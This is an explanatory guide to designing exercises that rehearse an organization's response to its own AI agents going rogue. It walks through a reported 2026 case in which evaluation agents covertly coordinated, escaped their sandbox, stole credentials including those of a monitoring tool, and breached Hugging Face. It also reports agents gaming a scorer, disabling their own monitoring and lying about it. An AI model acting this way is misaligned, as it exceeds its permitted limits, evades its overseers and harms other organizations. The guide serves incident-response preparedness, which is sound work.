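# Designing realistic rogue-agent exercises to test an organization's incident response

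## What a rogue-agent exercise is

In a rogue-agent exercise, an organization rehearses its response to one of its own AI agents breaking the limits set for it. An AI agent is software built around a generative model that acts on its own to carry out a task it was given, for example by running code, sending messages or moving files. The people who would handle a real incident work through an invented one. They receive alerts, decide whether to stop the agent, work out whom to tell, and afterwards review their mistakes. Companies have rehearsed break-ins by hackers this way for years, and armed forces have played wargames for much longer, but exercises in which a company's own software causes the incident are newer.

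The designer of a rogue-agent exercise tries to put a team in roughly the position OpenAI was in during July 2026, but with nothing at stake. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed a break-in. OpenAI was a customer, and contacted it the next day to find out whether the intruder had reached any OpenAI data. On 19 July one of OpenAI's own monitoring tools raised an alert about unusual activity involving accounts and access, and on 20 July the company found evidence that the intruders were its own agents, as Fortune (2026) reported. For the three days before that, OpenAI had responded to the break-in as a possible victim.

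### What counts as a control incident

The most usable definitions come from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of ten voluntary practices issued in October 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA), and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The agencies wrote them mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but say they may also suit companies that only deploy such agents.

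The agencies use "super intelligence", or SI, where most people would write AI, and their guidance is not limited to machines smarter than any human. They define an SI agent as a system with at least one generative model and software that gives it tools and some discretion in using them. Many products already on sale fit this definition. The agencies' terminology changed during 2026. In the spring, NIST invited people to a workshop on "AI Incident Management", but its November bulletin about the same event is titled *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

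A control incident is an event in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The operator is the organization that runs the agent and sets its task and limits. Those limits can be implicit, so an action can break them even if nobody explicitly prohibited it. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but foreseeably could have. The trade press calls an agent that causes a control incident a "rogue AI agent", as in the headline of Townsend (2026), *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

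"Nobody instructed" also rules out instructions from attackers. An attacker might hide instructions in a web page that the agent reads (a prompt injection), or someone might deliberately train a hidden trigger for bad behavior into the model (a backdoor). The agencies count the agent's resulting actions as instructed and do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. A scenario that ends by revealing a hidden attacker therefore rehearses an ordinary intrusion with an unusual tool. Participants can't know at the start which kind of event they are in, and finding out is a fair part of the test.

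The harm can extend beyond computer systems, and it can stay within the company. The NSA's press release (2026) lists agents that reach unauthorized systems, move sensitive data or exploit vulnerabilities. The joint guidance adds agents that operate machinery, contact outsiders or make payments without permission. The press release also refers to "real-world impacts", but the joint definition is the better guide here because it covers actions that affect no external party. An agent that disables the oversight of its own work on an internal server can qualify. A control incident can be small and end within hours, whereas *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses "loss of control" for cases in which human oversight fails to constrain a general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic results.

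### The stages of a response and the people in them

The agencies sort their ten practices into five stages. The right-hand column below shows a typical division of labor, which varies between companies.

| Stage | What the practices call for | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical limits on agents; staff who are ready to respond | The team that owns the agent, with security |
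| Detect | Monitoring for unexpected activity; checking and securing the monitors | Security |
| Respond | Collecting and keeping evidence; shutting down the unwanted activity | Security and the agent's team, with an executive if stopping is expensive and legal advice on evidence |
| Recover | Verifying and strengthening containment before the agent resumes | The agent's team does the repairs, security checks them, an executive approves the restart |
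| Report | Coordinating with affected parties; notifying government; informing the public | Legal, communications and executives |

Older guidance instead divides incident response into the six steps that generations of security analysts learned, which Trent (2026) lists in *We're Still Running 1990 Incident Response in a 2026 World*: preparation, identification, containment, eradication, recovery and lessons learned. Eradication means deleting the intruder's software. This step has no obvious counterpart when the software belongs to the company and the company plans to run it again. In the recovery step, responders must therefore decide whether to put the agent back into service, a decision that a team responding to ransomware never faces.

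"Reporting" also needs a clear definition. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a talk at NIST's May workshop, the industry body Frontier Model Forum used "incident reporting" only for formal notification to a government authority. The agencies' reporting stage is wider because it also includes notifying affected companies and the public. Communications staff can't wait for the earlier stages to finish, since a customer may call while the agent is still running.

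Taking part in a response is different from having the authority to make decisions about it. In *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026), Andrea Brennen of In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, lists nine topics that a response policy should settle. The list has separate entries for the people involved, the people who make decisions and the people accountable for the response. Another entry covers when to keep watching a misbehaving system and when to cut it off. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (2026), Robert Saul, who runs the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers through security incidents, recommends writing a decision tree for each AI component in advance. The tree should record what the component does for the business, how staff could contain it, the consequences of each option, and who has the authority to accept them. Rules about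 who has this authority are called decision rights, and they are among the first things an exercise tests.

### Who runs an exercise, and with what

The participants play their own roles in the organization. They learn about the invented event only through injects, which are pieces of information or events that the control team delivers during play, such as an alert, a log file, or a call from an angry customer. The control team (the "white cell" in wargaming) runs the exercise and keeps it safe. It works from an event list, a timetable that pairs each inject with the response it should test. A red team decides what the adversary, in this case the agent, does. Evaluators watch and take notes but don't join the discussion.

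A rogue-agent exercise might start with a company's agent copying customer records to a new database. At ten o'clock the control team gives the on-call analyst an alert that the agent's account has created two new access keys. She says she would phone the agent's owner. The owner, also a participant, says the migration is due at noon and the keys are probably part of it. Meanwhile, the red team has decided that the agent is using one of the keys to open a backup server, and the control team will release the log that proves this only if somebody asks for it. An evaluator records when anyone first proposes stopping the agent and whether that person has the authority to order it. Some organizations run the exercise as a conversation around a table, and others run it in real time with participants at their usual desks.

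Variants of the method are well established. Google practitioners, in O'Reilly's *Practicing Incident Response Readiness (Preparedness)*, recommend disaster role-play and suggest recreating incidents the team has really had. Exercises about AI exist too, but most of those with published descriptions don't involve an agent acting on its own. For example, the first AI tabletop exercise that CISA ran with industry lasted four hours and simulated a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. Brennen describes a 60-minute role-play in which a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for spotting deepfakes, just as officials are relying on it to judge a politically explosive video.

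### What changes when the intruder is the company's own agent

An ordinary cyber exercise begins with an intruder, but a rogue agent usually has legitimate access. Its operator gave it an account, keys and a reason to use at least some of the systems it touches, so the analyst has to ask whether the account is doing its job, rather than whether someone has stolen it. Security teams often lack the records to answer. Saul reports that AI systems create service accounts, keys and tokens that never appear in the inventories responders use, so the team can't tell how far the system can reach or what part of the business would stop if they revoked its access. He was writing about compromised systems, but the missing inventory is just as much of a problem when there is no attacker.

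Unlike an outside attacker, a rogue agent has an owner inside the organization who may well argue for letting it finish. The owner probably understands the agent better than the security team does, and may be right. Saul has seen customers improvise and do more damage than the attacker would have, by killing an agent and corrupting data that other systems depend on, or by cutting off a component and taking down the live service. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) also warns that responders may suspend far more than they need to if they can't see why a system acted or how far the trouble extends. "Always pull the plug" is therefore a poor lesson, and responders will learn it from an exercise in which stopping the agent disrupts nothing.

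Responders to a human intrusion predict the next move from what such intruders tend to want, such as money or secrets. With an agent, the task its operator set is probably the better predictor, and the owner is again the person who knows that task. After the July incident, Hugging Face employee Adrien Carreira told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and that every destructive command it sent to the cloud provider carried a setting that only simulates the action. OpenAI said that its models were trying to solve the test it had given them, but they still broke into another company's systems.

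Most incidents may well be accidents. Brennen cites an analysis of 169 AI incidents reported in the media between 1988 and 2021, 95% of which involved no attacker. That sample predates modern agents, so it is weak evidence of how often they go wrong. TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* quotes a more recent forecast, by the Gartner analyst Craig Porter, that internal violations will cause at least 80% of unauthorized AI transactions. It seems safer to rely on Brennen's warning that a team can need weeks to understand why an AI system failed. People therefore have to decide what to do with the agent long before they can explain the failure.

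Agents also work faster than people can convene. By the time a team starts to investigate, an AI system may have made thousands of decisions, according to TechTarget. Trent criticizes existing playbooks for assuming that a person carries out every step, from reading the alert to working out the scope and isolating the machine. Speed is not the only problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had an alert about its agents on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. It is not clear that a faster alert would have changed that decision.

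There may also be more than one agent to stop. CyberScoop quotes a description of the July incident as the work of "an automated agent collective". The agencies expect such cases, since they advise operators to restrict communication between agents to intended channels and to watch for ways an agent could copy its own model. Participants therefore need to know how many copies are running, whose accounts they are using, and whether a halted copy has left work that another will pick up.

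Finally, the responders may need AI to do their own jobs. SANS, a security training organization, drew up a readiness questionnaire from the failures in an incident, and one of its questions is what happens if your model provider refuses to process your evidence halfway through the response. A provider's safety filters can flag malicious code no matter who submits it. If a company's analysts use the same model as the rogue agent, switching off the model would also take away their tools. NIST's standard incident-response guide does not settle this. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, told the May workshop that the current revision doesn't presume defenders use AI.

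### What the official guidance leaves open

Practice 2.2 of the October guidance tells organizations to "run drills and simulations" for control incidents, including detection, response, recovery and reporting. This advice takes up one sentence, with pointers to general cybersecurity documents. The surrounding text includes some material useful for designing a drill. It says operators should write a policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, agree on severity criteria, and open a channel for outsiders to report trouble. The sentence on drills gives no advice on what the simulated agent should do, who should take part, or how to judge whether the drill went well.

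The standard incident response guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), covers every kind of organization and cybersecurity incident. At a workshop, Nelson listed AI's possible roles in such incidents as target, deceiver, and force multiplier for attackers or defenders. An agent acting on nobody's behalf fits none of these roles. His colleagues Raunak and Cihon had noticed this problem. In *AI Incident Management* (2026), which opened the same workshop, they separated attacks on AI from harm that AI causes through misuse or malfunction, asked whether existing guidance was enough, and proposed a second line of work to address such harm.

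More than 400 people from government, industry and academia took part in that workshop on 14 May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face break-in. NIST published its report on the event, IR 8621, in November. According to NIST's summary, the report covers gaps in preparedness and response, and the remaining work includes revising the standard guide, exploring new resources to help model developers prepare, and clarifying the responsibilities of a model's developers, deployers and users. Brennen's slides from the workshop state more bluntly that "few organizations are prepared to respond to AI failures". This is a practitioner's judgment with no survey to support it, but it fits Saul's account of customers who make up their containment plan during the incident. Another speaker, Thompson, in *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, listed preparing for failures of agentic systems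 among the gaps NIST might help to close, along with the question of who should act when an incident occurs.

Another criticism, made by Parnes (2026) in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, is that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies do tell operators to coordinate with affected parties, but they address the company whose agent it is. The affected company also needs to rehearse its response, and the SANS questionnaire includes a relevant question: if a vendor's internal test breaches your systems, does your plan say whom to call, what to ask for and what you owe your customers?

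## How OpenAI responded to its own agents in July 2026

OpenAI's 37-page technical report, published on 26 August 2026, is the fullest public record of people handling a control incident. News coverage focused on what the agents did to Hugging Face, but the report's account of what the staff saw, what they decided, and how long it took them is more useful for designing an exercise.

The main weakness of this record is that OpenAI wrote it. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from advanced AI, sent three researchers to OpenAI for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) looked at the agents, mostly between 7 and 13 July, but OpenAI's investigation process and planned fixes were outside their scope.

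In July the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can hack. OpenAI ran the test without some of its usual safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, though the agents shared an internal server running Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages. Most of what staff noticed before 19 July happened on or through that server.

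### A warning that stopped short of the leaders

Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board that OpenAI had not set up. Agents in separate training runs were leaving notes for one another on the package server. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. Nobody opened an incident until the server's crash prompted one forty days later. At that point, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know that the message board existed.

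OpenAI has not explained why the observation went no further, but it says more generally that the behavior of agents may not "fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". That seems plausible here, because models often try odd things in training and a note left on a server doesn't look like a break-in. A researcher who sees such a note may have no obvious person to report it to. An exercise that opens with an alert to the security team would not test for this problem.

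### The wrong severity call on 27 June

The alert of 27 June came from a security tool that had detected scanning on the internal network. The responders investigated it well. They traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, found the message board, and worked out that agents were using the package server to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run could continue.

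OpenAI again gives no reasoning. One likely explanation is that a test of hacking ability produces activity that looks like hacking, so the evidence was consistent with the test working as planned. The responders also seem not to have known the most important fact, that agents had gained administrator access to the package server the evening before. OpenAI mentions no evidence of this reaching them until 5 July. Still, they already knew that supposedly isolated agents were communicating and moving through the network, which would have been enough for a more cautious team.

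OpenAI's technical report says of this period that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A summary OpenAI published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says "should have" instead. The second wording is more useful for a review because it concedes that the response was wrong, not just that a better one was possible.

### A restart before anyone understood the cause

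Late on 4 July, the agents used the package server so heavily that it became unavailable. An alert followed on 5 July, and responders found an unauthorized account and other signs that something had taken control of the server. According to OpenAI's timeline, the company opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC. The responders took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 the next morning. On 6 July the responders reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July.

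At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached the internet again by a different route. This had taken them about a day at most. By that afternoon, they also had a new message board.

OpenAI responded to the compromised server quickly and competently. The responders kept the evidence, closed the hole and told the vendor. But the agents had caused the compromise, and OpenAI put them back to work on the same kind of task. Some of those tasks may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. An agent stuck on one of them had the same reason to look for a way around it on 8 July as in June.

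Rebuilding the server also cleared the message board, which OpenAI describes as a side effect. If leaders had known about the board, they might have asked why agents in separate runs were cooperating and whether it would happen again. Even so, they might not have delayed the restart, since the on-call staff knew about the board in June and let the run continue.

### Hugging Face and the unknown intruder

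The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between Saturday 11 July and Monday 13 July. The following Thursday, Hugging Face publicly reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole intrusion (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). It did not know which model powered the agents or who was running them.

Hugging Face therefore treated the intruder as an outside attacker. It closed the vulnerabilities, rebuilt the affected machines, revoked credentials, hired forensic specialists, reported the break-in to law enforcement, and advised users to replace their access tokens. *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey, 2026) reports that many experts assumed a foreign government was probing defenses. Most of Hugging Face's steps would have been right whoever the attacker was. But because it didn't know whose agents they were,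 it could not call OpenAI, the one company able to turn them off. Hugging Face ended the attack by itself two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

Hugging Face wanted AI models to help reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events, but the commercial models it tried first refused because their safety filters blocked the attack code in the log. Few response plans would have covered this problem. Bailey identifies the providers as Anthropic and OpenAI, so OpenAI's own filters helped obstruct an investigation of OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines, which kept stolen credentials from leaving the company. It says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

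Hugging Face had also missed warnings. Its defenses blocked suspicious requests over several days, but no one acted on the resulting records, according to Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*. Kaspersky has an interest in this kind of lesson because it sells security products, but one of Hugging Face's announced fixes is consistent with that account. Serious alerts now page a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend had slowed the response.

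### Late attribution

When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, it already had some reason to suspect its own agents. Hugging Face had just described a swarm of agents that appeared to run on software built for security research. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI's responders had found that agents taking a security test had seized control of an internal server. Nobody seems to have connected the two incidents. Many outside attackers would also have fitted the description, and the leaders handling incidents didn't know how far OpenAI's agents had already gone. Attribution in July was probably slower because the warning had not reached those leaders in May and June.

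The two companies made the connection by matching evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. They called Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face also reported that its investigation had found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found that name. If it was before the call on 17 July, asking the right question on that call could have established the connection three days earlier.

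OpenAI was also lucky to discover its role in the Hugging Face intrusion when it did. The alert that led to the discovery concerned agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems on 19 July, and OpenAI says that this activity played no part in the intrusion. If the agents had not attacked those systems, OpenAI might have learned of its role from Hugging Face instead.

### Five hours and 34 minutes on 19 July

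OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37. The agents kept working in between, and OpenAI's timeline is precise enough to show the consequences of the delay.

| Time (UTC) | Time since alert | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | 0 | The monitoring tool flags unusual activity involving accounts and access |
| 14:43 | 2 h 40 min | Agents steal credentials and use them to read 956 stored secrets |
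| 15:59 | 3 h 56 min | Agents take full control of a machine underneath their test environment |
| 16:48 | 4 h 45 min | An agent creates an administrator account on the package server |
| 17:34 | 5 h 31 min | Agents solve the task the test had set |
| 17:37 | 5 h 34 min | Responders begin stopping the runs |

The stolen secrets included credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with the tool. But from 14:43 onward, responders would have had reason to doubt the monitoring as well as the agents if they had known about the theft.

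OpenAI writes that it stopped the runs "shortly after investigating the initial alert". The investigation seems to have taken most of the time between the alert and the shutdown. The alert pointed to accounts associated with the package server, and staff only later linked it to ExploitGym, so at noon they may not have known which agents to stop. OpenAI has since begun building tools that can find and halt evaluations by workload, type of agent or task, which suggests that responders had no quick way to do this in July.

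### Ten days to shut everything down

The shutdown began at 17:37 on 19 July and continued the next day. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages. The account from 16:48 on 19 July remained active until 00:55, more than seven hours after the first stop. OpenAI also blocked ExploitGym from running at all on 20 July.

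By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down every workload that used the family of research models behind the intrusion. On 25 July, OpenAI also halted all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. On 29 July, it found and shut down another version from the same family that was still running with little traffic, so the report of a complete shutdown had been wrong for six days.

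OpenAI's public account also needed corrections. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the unnamed model "pre-release". A week later it said that it had never intended to release the model, and that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. The first statement also said the agents were looking for the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded five weeks later that the agents had spent most of their effort learning how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had labeled its findings preliminary, and waiting for certainty would have left Hugging Face's users without an explanation for longer. A communications team rehearsing this stage needs to practice publishing an incomplete account and correcting it later.

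The main intervals compare as follows:

| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| A team notices odd agent activity (around 26 May) | Staff open an incident (5 July) | About 40 days |
| On-call staff let the run continue (27 June) | Staff open an incident (5 July) | 8 days |
| Staff open an incident (5 July) | Evaluations resume (7 July) | About 2 days |
| Agents first obtain data from Hugging Face's internal systems (11 July) | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach (20 July) | 9 days |
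| Hugging Face discloses the breach (16 July) | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach (20 July) | 4 days |
| Alert (19 July, 12:03) | First stop (19 July, 17:37) | 5 h 34 min |
| Alert (19 July) | Last known shutdown (29 July) | 10 days |

The figure of 40 days is, if anything, too low, because the incident that staff opened on 5 July was about a compromised server. The total is about 54 days if the count runs to 19 July, when an alert finally led responders to stop the agents.

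The time taken to shut down the agents on 19 July is the easiest interval to score, but a faster shutdown would not have helped Hugging Face, the main victim, because the intrusion there had ended six days earlier. Staff could have prevented the intrusion by acting differently in May, on 27 June, or before the restart on 7 July. On each occasion, somebody at OpenAI had evidence and time to think. A company that only practices stopping agents quickly would not be practicing these earlier decisions, which mattered more to Hugging Face.

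### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's technical report lists four changes to its response process, all of them additions to an existing plan for AI safety incidents:

- Escalation triggers based on severity. OpenAI will define which behaviors staff must escalate, such as attempts to get around limits or unauthorized coordination between agents, and what response each severity level requires.
- An escalation protocol, so that a report of misbehavior reaches the right people whether it comes from software or from an employee.
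- Named teams that must take part in the response, including security and safety staff.
- Clearer decision rights over pausing or ending activity, isolating systems, notifying affected parties, and approving a restart.

These four items match the faults quite well. The escalation protocol might have brought the May observation to leaders' attention, and the triggers would have made the decision on 27 June depend less on judgment. But in August OpenAI still described most of this as work in progress, and none of the items commits the company to rehearsing the new process with the people who will have to follow it.

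OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of an alert from its chain-of-thought monitoring. This monitoring uses software to read the model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects the paged responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

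If this rule had applied to the alert of 19 July and both half-hours had been used in full, the pause would have come at 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets. That is a large improvement, and the best part of the rule is probably that responders no longer need to show that something is wrong before they stop a run. But the rule only helps if staff know what to pause, and it covers only alerts that a person or system has ranked as severe, which would not have helped on 27 June, when the mistake was in the ranking.

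OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. The company improved its monitors with hindsight and then tested them on records of the incident, so this is a favorable test. The test also shows only that a page would have gone out, and in June people carried on after receiving an alert and understanding much of what it meant.

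### What OpenAI left out

Some early criticism concerned the timeline. On 27 July, Bailey asked when OpenAI had learned that its test had escaped, whether it or Hugging Face had found the link, and what other targets there were. The August report answered much of this. But it gave few reasons for the staff's decisions, which an exercise designer would most like to know. Outsiders cannot tell whether the on-call staff in June feared wasting an expensive run, thought they lacked the authority to stop it, or considered the behavior normal.

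Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents, and that its report contains less technical evidence than the one Hugging Face released on 29 July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, had already met OpenAI executives and then called for "radical transparency", release of the details for others to study, and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defense, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

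Bailey reads the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois and New York as not requiring a report of the incident. But in August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states asked it to preserve internal documents, Axios reported. An operator in this position has to keep records for investigators while its engineers rebuild the systems that hold them.

### Late notice and weakened monitoring in other cases

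The Hugging Face incident was one of several. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Two shorter cases involve decisions that the July record covers poorly.

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A team that ranks incidents only by damage would have ranked this one low and been unprepared for that reaction. A delay of months can include both the time before the operator finds the breach and the time it then spends deciding what to say. An exercise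 should separate the two, because better monitoring would shorten only the first.

Something similar had already happened when OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board. According to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had reported it. Executives may therefore first have to decide whether to disclose an incident when a journalist calls, weeks after some of their staff learned of it.

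The other case tests whether responders can trust what they see. On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent episodes in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Even a benign cause would leave responders with a gap in their records and a false statement from the agent. Participants might also argue about whether this was a control incident, since the agents were arguably following instructions. Under the agencies' definition, an agent can break limits that nobody wrote down, so a broad reading of a routine instruction would not rule out a control incident.

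### Decisions an exercise should force

A team can discuss all of this sensibly for an afternoon without committing to anything. The exercise should put participants in positions where they have to choose, including these:

- Does a strange observation by a researcher become an incident? Somebody has to decide whom to call, and the person who receives the call has to decide whether to wake anyone else.
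- Should the run stop while the evidence still fits normal work? This was the decision on 27 June, and it is only a fair test if stopping costs something.
- What exactly should stop? The options range from one agent to every copy of the model, and someone has to check the claim that nothing is still running.
- Who can order the stop if the agent's owner objects or the usual decision-maker does not answer?
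- What must responders preserve before they wipe or rebuild a system?
- Which records can they still trust once an agent may have reached the monitoring tools, and how much weight should they give to the agent's own account?
- Is the agent safe to restart? The person approving it should have to say what caused the incident and what has changed since, beyond the repair of whatever the agent broke.
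- Could another company's breach be ours? Someone should have to compare the victim's evidence with the operator's own logs before assuming that the operator is a bystander.
- When should the operator tell an affected company or government, if it suspects its agent but can't yet prove it?
- What should the first public statement include, and who will correct it when part of it turns out to be wrong?

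## Choosing what to test, in which format and with whom

A testable objective specifies an actor, an action, a condition and a standard. Planning for an exercise usually starts with a vaguer worry, which for rogue agents is often "could we stop it?" Nobody can score the answer, because the question doesn't specify who would stop the agent, what exactly they would have to stop, under what circumstances, or how fast.

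*Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), a US manual for emergency planners, gives a sample objective in which the staff of an imaginary city have to send out a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of hearing about it, following the city's emergency plan. The plan matters because an exercise measures people against what they were supposed to do. Brennen recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, covering what to do with the system after a failure until someone finds the cause. A company without such a plan should probably start with a workshop, which in HSEEP is a working meeting that produces a plan or procedure.

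The time limit is the hardest part to get right. It is better to base it on how much the agent could do before the damage became permanent than to copy a round number from another organization's policy, such as OpenAI's 30 minutes. An agent that pays suppliers might need a limit of a few minutes, while one that drafts internal reports could probably run until morning. OpenAI's agents were reading stored secrets less than three hours after the alert of 19 July, so a three-hour limit would have been too long.

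Here are three objectives that an evaluator could score:

- With the agent's owner unreachable at 3 a.m., the on-call engineer stops every running copy of the purchasing agent within 20 minutes of a severe alert, and a colleague confirms from the job records that none is left.
- When a researcher reports that agents are behaving oddly but has no evidence of harm, the duty security lead assigns a severity level under the company's policy and informs the named executive within one hour.
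- When another company reports a break-in by unknown AI agents, the incident lead has the victim's evidence compared with the company's own agent logs and gives the victim a first answer within four hours.

Each matches something that went wrong at OpenAI in 2026: the mistaken report of a complete shutdown, the message board that leaders never heard about, and the late discovery of the link to Hugging Face.

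"Demonstrate a coordinated and effective response to a rogue AI agent" would be a bad objective, because no observer could tell a team that it had failed. Any group of competent people who talk to each other for three hours will look coordinated, and "effective" could mean stopping the agent in ten minutes or stopping it eventually.

Audit questions are a good source of exercise objectives. One item in the SANS questionnaire is to pick a service account at random, find out what it has done in the last 90 days and what it can reach, and time how long this takes. Another is to find out how long it would take to replace every credential, and when the company last did this "for real rather than on paper". To become objectives, both need only a named person and a time limit.

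In HSEEP, planners settle the scope and objectives before they choose a scenario. Planners of rogue-agent exercises can easily get this order wrong, because inventing the agent's misbehavior is more fun than setting objectives. It also helps to have few objectives, and three are probably enough for a half-day exercise.

### What each format can show

HSEEP divides exercises into discussion-based and operations-based types. A discussion is usually the right format for going over a new policy, but finding out whether responders can carry it out requires an operations-based exercise. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006; NIST SP 800-84) gives typical times and staffing. It was written for exercises within a single organization, so its figures probably understate the work when a supplier or customer joins in.

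A seminar is a briefing with little input from the audience. An hour is enough to tell a few hundred employees what a control incident is and whom to call about one. If the speaker asks questions, the organization may also learn that hardly anyone knew the policy existed. A seminar can't show whether people would follow the policy on a busy day.

In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator presents a scenario and asks the participants what they would do. According to Grance and colleagues, this typically takes two to eight hours, or two to four for executives. It also needs someone to record the discussion and at least a month of planning, or three months for a complex exercise. This is the easiest way to learn that two managers each think the other can order a stop, or that nobody has a phone number for the model's supplier.

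The weakness of a tabletop is that participants describe actions without carrying them out. Anyone can say "we'd stop the affected runs", but on 19 July OpenAI's responders seem to have needed hours to work out which runs those were. Participants also know from the invitation that the exercise is about a rogue agent, so they are unlikely to let it carry on after the first odd alert, which is what OpenAI's on-call staff did on 27 June.

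A game adds rules and often an opposing team. *Exercise Descriptions*, from FEMA, the US emergency management agency, explains that the consequences of a player's move can follow a script or be decided by the organizers during play. For example, if responders revoke one of the agent's keys, the red team can have the agent switch to another account. The responders then have to deal with the result of acting too narrowly, which rarely happens in a tabletop. But a game can't establish that a real agent would make the same move, and players may end up learning the red team's guesses about what an agent would do. A game need not take longer to play than a tabletop, but it takes more preparation because somebody has to write the rules, play the agent and judge the moves.

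A drill tests one procedure for real and in isolation. Under HSEEP, the procedure must already be clearly defined, and organizers measure the result against an established standard. For agents, the obvious procedures to drill are stopping the agent, revoking its credentials and paging the people who decide. Grance and colleagues use "test" for live checks of systems, such as cutting the power to one, and reserve "exercise" for simulated emergencies. A drill can reveal that the stop command misses two of nine running copies, which no discussion would have uncovered, but not whether anybody would have given the command. A few people can often run a drill in an hour or so, and the interruption to the agent's work may well be a bigger expense than their time.

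In a functional exercise, people do their real jobs in real time while the event is simulated. Grance and colleagues say it lasts several hours to several days and takes three to six months to plan. It also needs a larger staff: a director, controllers who release the injects, data collectors, and simulators who play everyone absent, such as customers or the police. This format exposes delays that nobody would think to mention in a discussion. For example, the on-call engineer may be asleep, the lawyer may want the logs that a colleague is about to wipe, or a customer may call before the executives have agreed on what to say. But if nobody touches the live agent, the exercise can't show whether the stop works or what else it breaks, so the designer can add a drill to test that.

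A full-scale exercise usually involves several organizations and moves real people and equipment, and it is typically the most complex and expensive format in HSEEP. In a rogue-agent exercise, the operator, its cloud provider and an affected company might shut down and rebuild real systems together. This would be the best way to practice matching evidence across companies, as OpenAI and Hugging Face had to do on 20 July. Most companies would struggle to justify the cost, and a functional exercise with one outside company probably provides most of the benefit. Buyers should check what "full-scale" means in an offer, because Grance and colleagues use the term for an exercise of one organization's entire plan, with no outsiders required.

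The table pairs objectives with the cheapest format that would give a useful answer. The objectives are in short form, without their time limits.

| Objective | Format | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Staff know what to report, and to whom | Seminar with a few questions | Whether they would report it |
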